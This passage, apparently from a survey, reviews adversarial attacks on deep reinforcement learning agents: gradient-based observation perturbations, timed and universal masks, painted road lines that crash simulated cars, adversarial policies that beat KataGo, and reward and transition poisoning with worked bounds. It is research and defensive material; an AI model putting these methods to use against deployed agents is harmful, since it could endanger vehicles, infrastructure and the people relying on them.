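The first lag makes RL researchers look slower than they were. The attacks of 2004 and 2005 were on older kinds of classifier, such as spam filters, and deep RL did not exist until about 2013. The 2017 papers took their methods from more recent attacks on neural networks. Behzadan and Munir used the fast gradient sign method, a quick way to compute a misleading input, and so did Sandy Huang's team. Goodfellow and co-authors had posted that method in late 2014, so the relevant lag is closer to two years.

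An agent's observation corresponds to a classifier's input, which explains why sensing attacks appeared as soon as security researchers turned to deep RL.

The reward corresponds more loosely to the label, the correct answer that a classifier receives for each training example. In 2018 Ma and co-authors altered rewards in contextual bandits, a simple form of RL in which the agent makes separate choices rather than planning a sequence. Contextual bandits are about as close as RL comes to learning from labelled examples. Later reward attacks targeted settings where a reward's effects spread through a whole sequence of decisions.

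Attacks on an agent's actions have no counterpart in attacks on classifiers. A classifier's task ends with its answer, whereas an agent's action still has to pass through a motor or a network before it affects the world. The earliest action attack in the tables is from 2019, two years after the first attacks on observations. But Huang and colleagues cite control engineering research from as early as 2010 on attacks against actuators and their communication channels. Security researchers who moved into RL mostly borrowed from machine learning, so they started with the attacks already known in that field.

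The timeline does not fully explain the order, because it sorts attacks by their aim and not by the signal they change. For instance, the first poisoning attack on RL in the timeline used false observations, although changing the reward would have been a more direct way to corrupt learning. Environment attacks do not fit the pattern well either. In 2018 Behzadan and Munir had already described an attack that moved obstacles on a road, which has no direct equivalent for a classifier because a classifier does not move through an environment. Adversarial policies are also hard to derive from attacks on classifiers, because they need an opponent that acts in the same environment as the victim.

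In 2022, Demontis and colleagues found that some attacks on other machine-learning systems had not yet been adapted to RL. They found no attack on RL that tested whether a particular record had been in the training data or reconstructed such data from the agent's behaviour, and no test-time attack meant to make a trained agent unavailable. Shumailov and co-authors had introduced "sponge" attacks on classifiers in 2021, which use inputs designed to slow the system down. Demontis and colleagues suggested adapting these to RL, where a delay could stop a real-time system from responding to the next input.

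## How do attacks on sensing work, and why did they attract so much work?

A policy network scores actions much as a classifier scores labels, so an attacker who can alter the observation looks for a small change that gives a bad action the highest score.

### How a small change flips a decision

Suppose a car must either brake or accelerate, and its observation consists of 100 numbers, called features. It brakes as long as the difference between the two action values, D = Q(brake) − Q(accelerate), is above zero. In the simplest case D is a weighted sum of the features:

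D = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀

Every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and D is currently 0.5, so the car brakes. The attacker changes every feature by 0.06, lowering those with positive weights and raising those with negative weights. Each change lowers D by 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.006, and together they lower it by 0.6, to −0.1, so the car accelerates.

Random noise of the same size would almost never do this, because most of the changes would cancel out. If the direction of each change were random, D would typically shift by about 0.1 × 0.06 × √100 = 0.06, a tenth as much. The gap widens with more features, because the effect of a deliberate attack grows with the number of features, while the effect of noise grows only with the square root of that number. An agent that copes well with noisy sensors can therefore still be easy to attack.

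A neural network is not a weighted sum, but it behaves roughly like one for very small changes. The gradient, which measures how much the output changes as each input changes, takes the place of the weights. The fast gradient sign method uses it to compute the whole alteration η in one step:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the observation, θ stands for the network's weights, y is the network's output, and ε is the most any feature may change. J is a loss that rises as the network moves away from the action it currently favours.

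In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Sandy Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked agents trained with three RL algorithms to play four Atari video games. Each observation consisted of the last four screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1. Changing each number by at most 0.001 often cut an agent's score by half or more. Agents trained with deep Q-learning were the most vulnerable.

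An ordinary image file has 256 levels of brightness, about 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, so it would round away a change of 0.001. A person can't see a change that small, but the attacker would probably have to make it inside the agent's software, after the camera or game has delivered the image, which limits who could carry out the attack.

Sandy Huang and colleagues also tried concentrating the same total change in a few pixels. With ε at 0.001, the total is about 28, enough to turn 28 of the 28,224 pixel values from black to white. In Pong, the best such change drew a false ball below the real one. These concentrated attacks did the most damage for a given ε.

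The attacks also worked in black-box form, where the attacker computes the alterations using a substitute agent trained on the same game. They did less damage when the two agents were trained with different algorithms, but the victim's score still fell significantly in most games. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, independently found that very small alterations easily fool such agents.

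### Choosing the moment and the destination

Sandy Huang and colleagues altered every observation, which is wasteful and makes the attack easier to detect. In Pong, the agent's choice matters when the ball is close to the paddle and hardly matters when it is far away. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the agent's own probabilities to tell these moments apart:

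c(s) = max π(s, a) − min π(s, a)

The maximum and minimum are over the available actions. If the agent would move up with probability 0.9 and down with probability 0.02, c is 0.88 and the moment is probably critical. If all its actions are about equally likely, c is close to zero. The attacker acts only when c reaches a chosen threshold, and then alters the image so that the agent takes the action it was least likely to take. Across five Atari games, attacking about a quarter of the time steps reduced the score as much as attacking all of them.

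Lin and colleagues also lured agents to a chosen state. They trained a video-prediction model to forecast the screen that would follow a series of actions. The attacker sampled 2,000 series, kept the 400 whose predicted final screens came closest to the target, and sampled new series similar to those. It then altered the current image so that the agent would take the first action in the best series, and planned again after each step.

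The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games when the target was up to 40 steps away. It did worse in the other two, where enemies appear at random and the video model predicted less accurately. The targets were states that a random series of actions had already reached, so the experiment did not show that an attacker could steer an agent into any harmful state.

Even an attack that alters few images may be detected if the agent can predict how the world should change and notices that the false observations don't match. According to *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025), a 2024 paper introduced "illusory" attacks to deceive agents. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) explains that this line of work judges an attack's stealth by whether such inconsistencies show.

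### Attackers that learn

A weakness of the gradient attack is that it pushes the agent away from its favoured action without regard for what happens later. The agent may switch to an action that is nearly as good, or make a mistake that it can easily correct. *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* criticises timing rules like the one above because they also ignore long-term effects and someone has to set the threshold by hand.

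One solution is to train the attacker by RL as well. As Wu and colleagues recount, Zhang and co-authors set out the mathematical framework for this. In each true state s, the attacker shows the victim a false state ν(s), and the victim picks its action from π(a | ν(s)). The world still responds to the true state. The attacker chooses ν to minimise the victim's return:

minimise over ν: E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], with aₜ drawn from π(· | ν(sₜ))

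If the victim's policy is fixed, the victim is effectively part of the attacker's environment. The attacker then has an ordinary RL problem in which its actions are false observations and its reward is the victim's loss. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) used a neural network as the attacker and alternated between training it and training the victim, to make the victim more robust.

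The attacker in *Deep-Attack* has a simpler task, because at each step it decides only whether to alter the observation. An existing gradient method makes the alteration. Part of the attacker's reward is the share of its attacks that change the victim's action, minus the share of steps on which it attacks. The rest depends on how much reward the victim has lost so far.

Learned attackers can be much stronger than simple ones. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) compared several attacks on Atari games and simulated robots, and found that an agent could perform well under simple attacks yet fail completely against a learned attacker that made changes of the same size. But learning to attack is hard when the observation is a whole screen. On the Atari games, an earlier learned attacker was still ineffective after as many training steps as the paper's own method needed. Surviving one attack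 is therefore weak evidence that an agent is secure, particularly if the attack was simple.

The newest work improves both kinds of attack. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* applies a gradient attack to agents that have two networks, an actor that chooses the action and a critic that estimates the action's value. The attack traces the gradient from the critic back through the actor to the observation, to find the change that leads to the action with the lowest estimated value. This avoids wasting effort on switching the agent to a harmless action. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses diffusion models, which many image generators also use, to guide the changes to what the agent observes.

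Agents trained to resist these attacks are still vulnerable. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness* describes 2023 work in which Korkmaz found directions of change that harm even the most robust agents. These directions do not depend on the policy, so an attacker does not need to study each victim separately.

### Universal and physical attacks

Computing a new alteration for every observation may take too long if the agent acts many times a second. A universal attack avoids this by preparing one alteration in advance and adding it to every image. Hussenot and co-authors' CopyCAT method, as *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes it, prepares one for each action a that the attacker might want:

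δₐ = the δ that maximises the average of π(a | x + δ) over a set of recorded observations x

During the attack, the attacker only has to add the mask δₐ for the desired action, which takes no passes through the network. Preparing the mask beforehand may take tens to thousands of passes. Such a mask is usually less effective than an alteration made for a single image.

Tekgul and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, tested universal attacks on three kinds of agent in three Atari games. The attacks could destroy an agent's performance entirely while changing no pixel by more than 0.01. They took about 0.027 milliseconds per image, around one six-hundredth of the time between frames at 60 frames a second. A change of 0.01 is more than two levels of brightness in an ordinary image file, so rounding would not remove it.

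The attacker still needs a way to insert the mask into the agent's input. A physical attack avoids this need by changing an object the camera sees, so strictly speaking it is an attack on the environment. Sandy Huang and colleagues suggested in 2017 that paint on a road might confuse a car's steering policy.

In *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, He and Gill (2019) painted black lines on a simulated road to mislead the car's driving model. The lines were highly effective when the car had to turn right, but less so when it had to drive straight. A follow-up, *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019), searched systematically for harmful patterns and caused cars to leave their lanes and crash. One likely cause was that the network treated the lines as a kerb or barrier like those that often appeared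 in left turns, so it steered sharply left when it should have turned right.

These two papers concern any neural network that steers directly from camera images, whether or not it learned by RL. Physical attacks designed for RL agents are rarer. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, examined 57 papers on test-time attacks and defences and found only two that altered a small patch of a deep RL agent's view, as a sticker would. They considered patches easier to use in practice than changes to a whole image, though probably less effective for a given strength.

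### Opponents that win by confusing the victim

An attacker who cannot alter the victim's sensors may still be able to move about in front of them. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Policies* that this can be enough for an attack. They attacked simulated humanoid robots that had learned two-player games by self-play, practising against earlier versions of their opponents. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it.

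Gleave and colleagues fixed the runner's policy and used RL to train a new blocker, rewarding it only for winning. The blocker could see what the runner did but had no access to its network. It trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the runner's training. A normal blocker beat this runner in 47% of games, while the new one won 86% without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

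Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so this blocker didn't win only because the runner had never met such a strange opponent.

Gleave and colleagues then "blinded" the runner by feeding it a fixed, ordinary position for the blocker instead of the true one. The blinded runner won 99% of games against the hostile blocker, but a normal blocker now beat it in 78% of games, up from 47%. So the hostile blocker had been winning by affecting what the runner observed, much as a sensing attack would.

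The method did not always succeed. In sumo wrestling, where a player who falls loses, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did. The attacker also did much worse when both players had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues attributed this to the attacker having fewer joint positions with which to influence the victim's observations (15, compared with 24 for humanoids).

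### Beating superhuman Go programs

The humanoid robots were not especially good at their games, so a better player might have been harder to fool. Lin and colleagues had suggested in 2017 that stronger agents may be more robust, because the better of their two Atari algorithms was usually more resistant to attack. Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups, offered a demanding test of this idea because the best programs are far stronger than any human.

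Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The attacker learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when searching ahead.

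The first attacker trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search. It secured one corner and left scattered stones elsewhere. KataGo then passed too early, and the attacker ended the game by passing too. Under the computer rules in use, KataGo got no points for much of its territory because the attacker's scattered stones were still there. Wang and colleagues stopped the attack by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games.

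A second attacker, trained against the protected program with about 14% of KataGo's training compute, led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. The attacker won every game when KataGo did not search.

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attacker still won most games. Go programmers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, the attacker won 97% of games against the original program and 96% against the protected one. At ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on good home hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

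People could also carry out the attack without a computer. One of the authors, an expert Go player, studied the attacking program's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games on a public server. The author won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a win for a human professional. Other players used the same idea against several other leading programs. The attacking program itself did less well against other programs, winning only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

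### Why a strong player loses to a weak one

The program that beat KataGo loses to amateur Go players, even though KataGo beats human professionals. The results form a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Skill at Go is therefore not a single quantity, so a player who can beat a champion is not necessarily better than the champion.

The circle is possible because in these games the attacker wins whenever the victim loses. The attacker does not need to play well if it can reach a position in which the victim blunders. An amateur does not make that blunder, which leaves the attacker with no way to win.

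Self-play can leave such weak points in a policy because the agent gets little practice in positions that players like itself rarely produce. In theory, an ideal form of self-play ends in a Nash equilibrium, where no opponent could exploit either player. The successful attacks show that these agents had not reached one.

Gleave and colleagues found traces of this inside the runner's network. They built a statistical model of the network's internal activity in games against a normal blocker. The hostile blocker caused the most unusual activity of any opponent they tried, slightly more unusual than a blocker moving at random did. In Go, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of a lost game. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before it lost the ring, too late for it to escape.

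### Attempts to repair the Go programs

Retraining a victim against its attacker stops that attacker. After Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner, the hostile blocker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But when they ran the attack again, a new blocker won at least as often as the first had. The new blocker had to trip the runner physically, which suggests that retraining made the runner harder to confuse.

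KataGo's developers tried something similar from December 2022, starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games, even at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the same strategy.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two more defences. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional network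 might have learned a local rule for judging groups of stones that failed on large groups.

| Victim | Repair | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Practice on newer attacks as well | 65,536 | 56% |
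| Specially trained KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New Go program | Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attackers in the table used some form of the ring strategy. Tseng and colleagues also found a different trick against the December 2023 version. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and the rule against repeating a board position then prevented it from recapturing. This attacker was trained with 6% of the computing power used to train its victim, and it won 91% of games at 512 visits.

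The win rates are only a rough measure of how well each repair worked, because the attackers had different amounts of training. The repairs made attacks harder. One attacker, trained from an early starting point against the nine-round victim, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Still, none of the programs became as robust as a human, who can learn to avoid the ring trap from a short explanation.

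The vision transformer failed too, so the convolutional design is unlikely to be the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining explanation. They suggest training against a much wider range of attacks, but finding attacks takes a lot of computing power. In the nine-round experiment, it took 18 times as much as defending against them.

Liu and colleagues offer a defence with a mathematical guarantee. They assume that the attacker controls the other player at only a fraction ε of the time steps, for instance because it has partly hijacked a drone. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the change in the victim's expected return is at most

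2ε / (1 − γ)²

This limit is of little use when the discount factor γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, but the limit is 200 for an attacker who has control 1% of the time (ε = 0.01). The limit is informative only if ε is below 0.5%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may be loose.

Their defence trains the attacker and the victim together at different speeds, and they prove that the victim's policy converges to the most robust one available. In experiments on a tiny poker game and simulated sumo wrestling, the defence was more stable and robust than the common alternatives. Both games are far simpler than Go, so the proof does not yet solve the problem that Tseng and colleagues encountered.

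### Attacks by a bystander

In all these games the attacker is the victim's opponent, but on a road it may be just another driver. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained attackers that take no part in the victim's task and tested them in the strategy game StarCraft II and a simple driving simulator.

A bystander cannot see the victim's reward, so Peng and colleagues rewarded the bystander for visible signs of the victim's failure, such as damage or delay to its task. Because the bystander also sees only part of the scene, they trained a second network to estimate the reward at each step from what the bystander could observe. They adjusted this network until its estimates for a whole game added up to a score based on the final result.

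In a StarCraft battle between two teams of eight, the victims' success rate fell from 95% to 8% once the bystanders were present. It fell from 100% to 12% in a motorway scenario and from 72% to 28% at a road junction.

The driving scenes had many attackers. The junction, for example, had three hostile cars, one victim and two other cars, so the attackers may have won partly by getting in the victim's way. A test like the one with the blinded runner could show how much of the effect came from confusing the victim and how much from blocking it.

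Peng and colleagues also tried several defences. In one StarCraft scenario, retraining the victims raised their success rate under attack from zero to 80%, but lowered their success rate when not under attack from 95% to 35%. PATROL, a defence designed for two-player games, kept the victim's success rate at 82% against a single bystander. That rate fell to 38% when the researchers changed the number of bystanders and retrained them.

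### Why researchers wrote so many papers on sensing attacks

The best-documented reason for the amount of work on these attacks is that ready-made attacks on classifiers were already available. Sandy Huang and colleagues chose the fast gradient sign method because, they wrote, exploratory research commonly uses a method that needs little computation to produce alterations, even if it succeeds less often. Wu and colleagues call altered observations one of the most extensively studied forms of attack on deep RL. Both they and *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) link this work to earlier research on supervised learning, which includes image classification.

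Easy-to-run test environments probably also helped, though this is an inference, since these papers do not give ease of use as the reason for choosing a game. Many experiments used Atari games or simulated robots, so researchers could run thousands of attacks without damaging anything. Gleave and colleagues downloaded victims that another team had already trained, and could train an attacker in about eight hours on four processor cores. The ring attack on KataGo, by contrast, took 2,223 GPU days, or about six years on a single graphics processor. The amount of computing needed may explain why much of the research on attacking Go programs comes from one overlapping team. Adam Gleave is an author of the humanoid paper and both main Go papers.

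Sensing attacks are also easy to compare. A researcher can report the largest change allowed to any pixel and the resulting drop in score, and others can then try to cause a larger drop within the same limit. The attacks are also useful for training more robust agents. Both advantages are clear from the papers, but we can only guess how much they added to the amount of research.

The practical danger of these attacks explains less of the interest in them. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) points out that most existing attacks alter observations directly and so need real-time access to the agent. Gleave and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Peng and colleagues justify their own attacks partly by arguing that such access is often unrealistic.

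Standen, Kim and Szabo said that attacks made through ordinary actions in a shared environment were the most feasible kind they reviewed, but they listed only six papers on them. They also called these attacks the most difficult and least effective. The computing power used in the Go attacks supports calling them difficult, but a 97% win rate against KataGo is hard to reconcile with calling them the least effective.

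Researchers still find observations the easiest place to start. *Reward-Preserving Attacks*, from January 2026, tested only attacks on observations and left experiments on changes to the environment's dynamics for future work.

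## How do attacks on reward work, and what has been proved about them?

An attack on rewards during training changes the policy the agent learns, so the harm continues after the attack ends, unlike the harm from an attack on a trained agent's sensors. The main results are theorems about how far an attacker must falsify the rewards and what the attacker must know.

### How a false cost spreads

Some of these papers use costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, so the agent prefers the action with the lowest value. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 is in state A. It can stop at a cost of 2, or move at no cost to state B, where it incurs a cost of 1 and the task ends. Moving has a discounted cost of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the agent moves.

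An attacker now reports the cost in B as 2.3. Going on appears to cost 0.9 × 2.3 = 2.07, so the agent learns to stop. The attacker has changed the agent's choice in A by falsifying a cost in B, and an engineer who checked only the costs in A would find nothing wrong. Once the agent has learned to stop, it reaches B only when it explores at random, so the attacker rarely has to falsify the cost again.

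### The smallest change that can work

Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, worked out how far false costs can move the values that Q-learning arrives at. They assumed that the attacker always reports the same false cost for the same action in the same state, which makes the attack harder to detect. Q-learning then still settles on a single set of values, which satisfies

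‖Q̃ − Q‖ ≤ ‖c̃ − c‖ / (1 − γ)

Here c and Q are the true costs and the values learned from them, c̃ and Q̃ are the false costs and the values learned from those, and ‖·‖ is the largest difference in any single entry. The bound divides by 1 − γ because the agent may incur a false cost at every step. If γ is 0.9 and every cost rises by 1.3, the total rise is 1.3 + 0.9 × 1.3 + 0.81 × 1.3 + … = 1.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 13. In the example above, the agent incurs the false cost only once, so no value changes by more than 1.3.

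The same inequality gives a minimum size for a successful attack. If at least one value must move by D before the attacker's chosen policy looks best, the attacker must change at least one cost by at least (1 − γ)D. In the example, the values of stopping and going on differ by 2 − 0.9 = 1.1. The attacker can close this gap by moving each value 0.55 towards the other, so D is 0.55. An attacker who keeps every change below 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.055 cannot make the agent stop.

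Huang and Zhu illustrated the result with a simulated hydroelectric reservoir, in which an agent opens or shuts a valve at three water levels. The best policy opens the valve when the reservoir is full. An attacker who wants the reservoir to overflow by keeping the valve shut at that level must, according to the bound, change at least one cost by at least 3.53. Solving the example's equations directly shows that the attacker must be able to change costs by 17.66, five times the guaranteed minimum. The bound is loose because the values move furthest when every cost rises by the same amount, which does not change the agent's preferences. To change the policy, the attacker must make some actions look worse than others.

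The guarantee applies only to attackers whose changes all stay below the threshold, and only to what the agent learns in the long run. It gives almost no protection when two actions have nearly equal values, because a tiny false cost can then reverse the choice. Such a reversal does limited damage, however, because an agent that always picks an action whose true value is within g of the best loses at most g / (1 − γ) in total. The threshold also depends on the true values, which an agent under attack has no direct way to learn.

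Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the same bound holds even if the attacker changes the false rewards from one step to the next. They also found a size above which an attack can always succeed:

Safe below: (1 − γ) × (smallest gap between the best and second-best actions) / 2

Attack possible above: (1 + γ) × (largest gap the attacker must reverse) / 2

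For the agent in state A, the limits are 0.055 and 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045. Between them, the formulas don't determine whether an attack can work, but this problem is small enough to solve by hand. If the attacker lowers the cost of stopping by 0.38 and raises both costs of going on by 0.38, stopping appears to cost 1.62 and going on appears to cost 0.38 + 0.9 × 1.38 = 1.622, so 0.38 is just enough to make stopping look better.

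### Poisoning a stored dataset

Some agents learn from a fixed record of past experience, which gives an attacker time to plan. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) studies an attacker who can read the whole dataset, knows the learning method and can change any reward. The learner averages the recorded rewards for each action in each state, estimates the transition probabilities by counting, then computes the best policy under these estimates.

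The attacker looks for the false rewards r closest to the true rewards r⁰ that make the chosen policy win:

minimise ‖r − r⁰‖, subject to Q(s, target action) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every state s and every other action a

The margin ε ensures that the target policy is the only optimal one. Once the attacker fixes a target policy, its values depend linearly on the rewards. This makes the problem convex, so standard software can find the smallest change to the rewards that achieves the attack and confirm that no smaller change would.

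Ma and colleagues proved that a solution exists for every target policy when the learner keeps a separate entry for each action in each state. The attacker can give every target action a reward of (1 − γ)ε and every other action −γε. The target actions then have a value of ε and the others zero, whatever the transition probabilities. This construction may require large changes to the rewards, but it shows that the attacker never has to alter the recorded states or actions.

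Their smallest example has two states. Staying in either one earns 1 and moving to the other earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying is worth 10 and moving is worth 9. Suppose an attacker wants the agent always to move, with a margin of 1. The smallest change to the rewards that achieves this is to swap them, so that moving earns 1 and staying earns nothing.

In larger tests, the attack needed smaller changes relative to the data. In one grid world, Ma and colleagues redirected the agent along a different route with a total change of 2.64, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes, compared with 21.61 for the original rewards on the same scale. In a vehicle simulation with 400 recorded steps, the total change was 0.73 and the original rewards measured 112.94, equivalent to changing rewards of typical size 5.6 by about 0.04 each. The vehicle then drove to the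 attacker's destination, one unit away from the correct one.

More data increases the total change an attacker must make to the rewards, but it doesn't make the learner proportionally safer, because the change needed per record doesn't have to grow. Ma and colleagues' upper limit on the total change grows in proportion to the number of records.

### Poisoning an agent while it learns

An attacker who interferes during learning must choose each false reward before knowing what the agent will do next. Zhang and colleagues assumed that this attacker knows the environment and the learning algorithm, and sees the agent's table of action values at every step.

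A simple attacker ignores the table and always gives the same false reward for the same event. This attack can take a very long time, because the agent must first reach, by chance, the states where the attacker wants to change its behaviour. Zhang and colleagues' agent picked a random action 10% of the time. With two actions available, it took the action it rated lower 5% of the time, so the chance of doing so four times in a row was 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. In the worst case, the time needed grows exponentially with the number of states.

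An adaptive attacker leads the agent to the target states. It starts with the one furthest from the agent's starting point and rewards each step towards it. Once the agent has learned the desired action there, the attacker moves on to the next target state while preserving what the agent has already learned. Zhang and colleagues proved that in grid worlds the time this attack takes grows only polynomially with the number of states, provided that the attacker targets few of them and can change the rewards by a large enough amount.

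Zhang and colleagues tested both attackers on a row of five states. The agent lost 0.1 per move and gained 1 at the right-hand end, while the attacker's target policy was to walk left into a wall. Over 100,000 steps, the simple attacker, limited to reward changes of 0.2, produced 9,430 steps in which the agent had not fully adopted the target policy. The adaptive attacker, allowed changes of up to 1, reduced this to about 30 steps. Using RL to improve the adaptive attack reduced it further, to 13.

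The adaptive attacker's advantage depends on those large changes. When changes were limited to 0.1, it did no better than an attacker who ignored the table. Both still succeeded, although the limit was below 0.132, the upper threshold at which the theory guarantees success. The smallest change that could work in this example may therefore be well below that threshold.

### Attacks on unknown learners

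Few real attackers can read a victim's table of values. In *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021) dropped the assumption that they can. Their attacker begins with no knowledge of the environment or the learning algorithms, but sees each state, action and true reward, and can replace the reward. The victims are a series of agents that learn the same task one after another. All must be "no-regret" learners, meaning that the share of steps on which they choose poor actions shrinks towards zero.

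The attack, called U2, has two phases. In the first, the attacker replaces every reward with a 0 or 1 chosen by coin flip. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that this makes the agents try every action in every state often enough for the attacker to estimate the real rewards and transitions. In the second, the attacker works out a range of environments consistent with those observations and chooses penalties that would make the agents learn the target policy in all of them.

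These penalties apply only to actions outside the target policy. The attacker reports the true reward whenever an agent does what the attacker wants, so an agent that has learned the target policy costs almost nothing to control. Rakhsha and colleagues measured the attacker's cost as the average change in reward per step, plus a penalty for each step on which an agent departs from the target. For an attacker who already knows the environment:

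average cost ≤ (largest penalty + λ) × (share of steps with poor actions)

The constant λ is the penalty for one departure. A better learner makes fewer poor choices, so attacking it incurs a smaller total penalty. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that, with suitable settings, U2's total penalty is not much larger than that of the best attack by an attacker with full knowledge.

They gave the example of a seller who posts fake purchases and reviews to mislead a shopping site's ranking system. U2 assumes an attacker with much more control than this seller, who can replace every reward that every agent receives. A site's owners might also notice the random rewards of the first phase.

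Other researchers tested black-box attacks on deep RL. Rakhsha and colleagues describe VA2C-P, a 2020 attack by Sun and co-authors, as performing strongly against several algorithms that adjust a policy directly. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) attacked agents without knowing their algorithms or the dynamics of their environments. By falsifying rewards on a small fraction of training steps, they made the agents learn poor policies in simulated control and robotics tasks. The attack worked on several widely used algorithms, but making an agent perform badly is easier than achieving Rakhsha and colleagues' aim, since there are many ways to perform badly.

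### Changing how the world responds

An attacker can also poison the transition probabilities instead of the rewards, which is called an environment attack. Suppose a third state, C, costs 10. If the attacker makes going on from A lead to C 15% of the time and to B otherwise, going on costs 0.9 × (0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 10), or about 2.12, so the agent learns to stop even though every cost it sees is true.

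In *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) analysed attackers who can change transitions, rewards or both. They argued that changing transitions is sometimes more natural than changing rewards, as in stock management, where supply and demand determine the next state and an attacker may be able to influence them. Their attacker knows the original rewards and transitions but not the agent's learning algorithm.

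The attacker makes an unwanted action less likely to lead to good states and more likely to lead to bad ones. How well this works depends on how much the states differ in value. Rakhsha and colleagues gave changes to rewards a price C_r and changes to transition probabilities a price C_p. Shifting probability from a good state to the worst one is the cheaper method when

γ × C_r × (value of the good state − value of the worst state) > 2 × C_p

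The 2 appears because each shift lowers one probability and raises another.

Changing transitions alone does not always work. If no state after A cost more than 2, continuing could never cost more than 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the agent would never prefer to stop. In a simulation with four states, Rakhsha and colleagues found that transition-only attacks became impossible when the target policy had to outperform other policies by a margin above 0.75. Attacks that could also change rewards still worked, and combining both kinds of change could require much less change than using either alone.

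They also attacked agents during learning, altering only the consequences of actions outside the target policy. The average amount of alteration kept falling against a no-regret learner but levelled off against Q-learning with a fixed rate of random exploration, because that agent kept trying other actions.

### When poisoning is too expensive

Ma and colleagues' proof that an attacker can teach any policy applies to problems represented as a table, where the attacker can change each reward independently. Larger problems often need features, which describe many states and actions with a few shared numbers, so changing the reward for one action may also change the reward for another.

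Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, examined this for linear Markov decision processes, in which both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in such features. They call a problem attackable for a given target policy if an attacker can make any no-regret learner follow that policy in almost all episodes, at an average cost per episode that falls towards zero as the number of episodes grows.

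Their test looks for new reward weights that give the target actions the largest possible advantage, ε*, under three conditions:

- In every state that the target policy visits, the target action's value exceeds that of every other action by at least ε*.
- The rewards for target actions in those states stay the same.
- The weights stay within a fixed size limit.

The problem is attackable exactly when ε* is above zero. Otherwise, the total change a successful attacker must make to the rewards grows at least in proportion to the number of episodes, even if the agent uses a standard algorithm with no defence. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call such a problem intrinsically robust.

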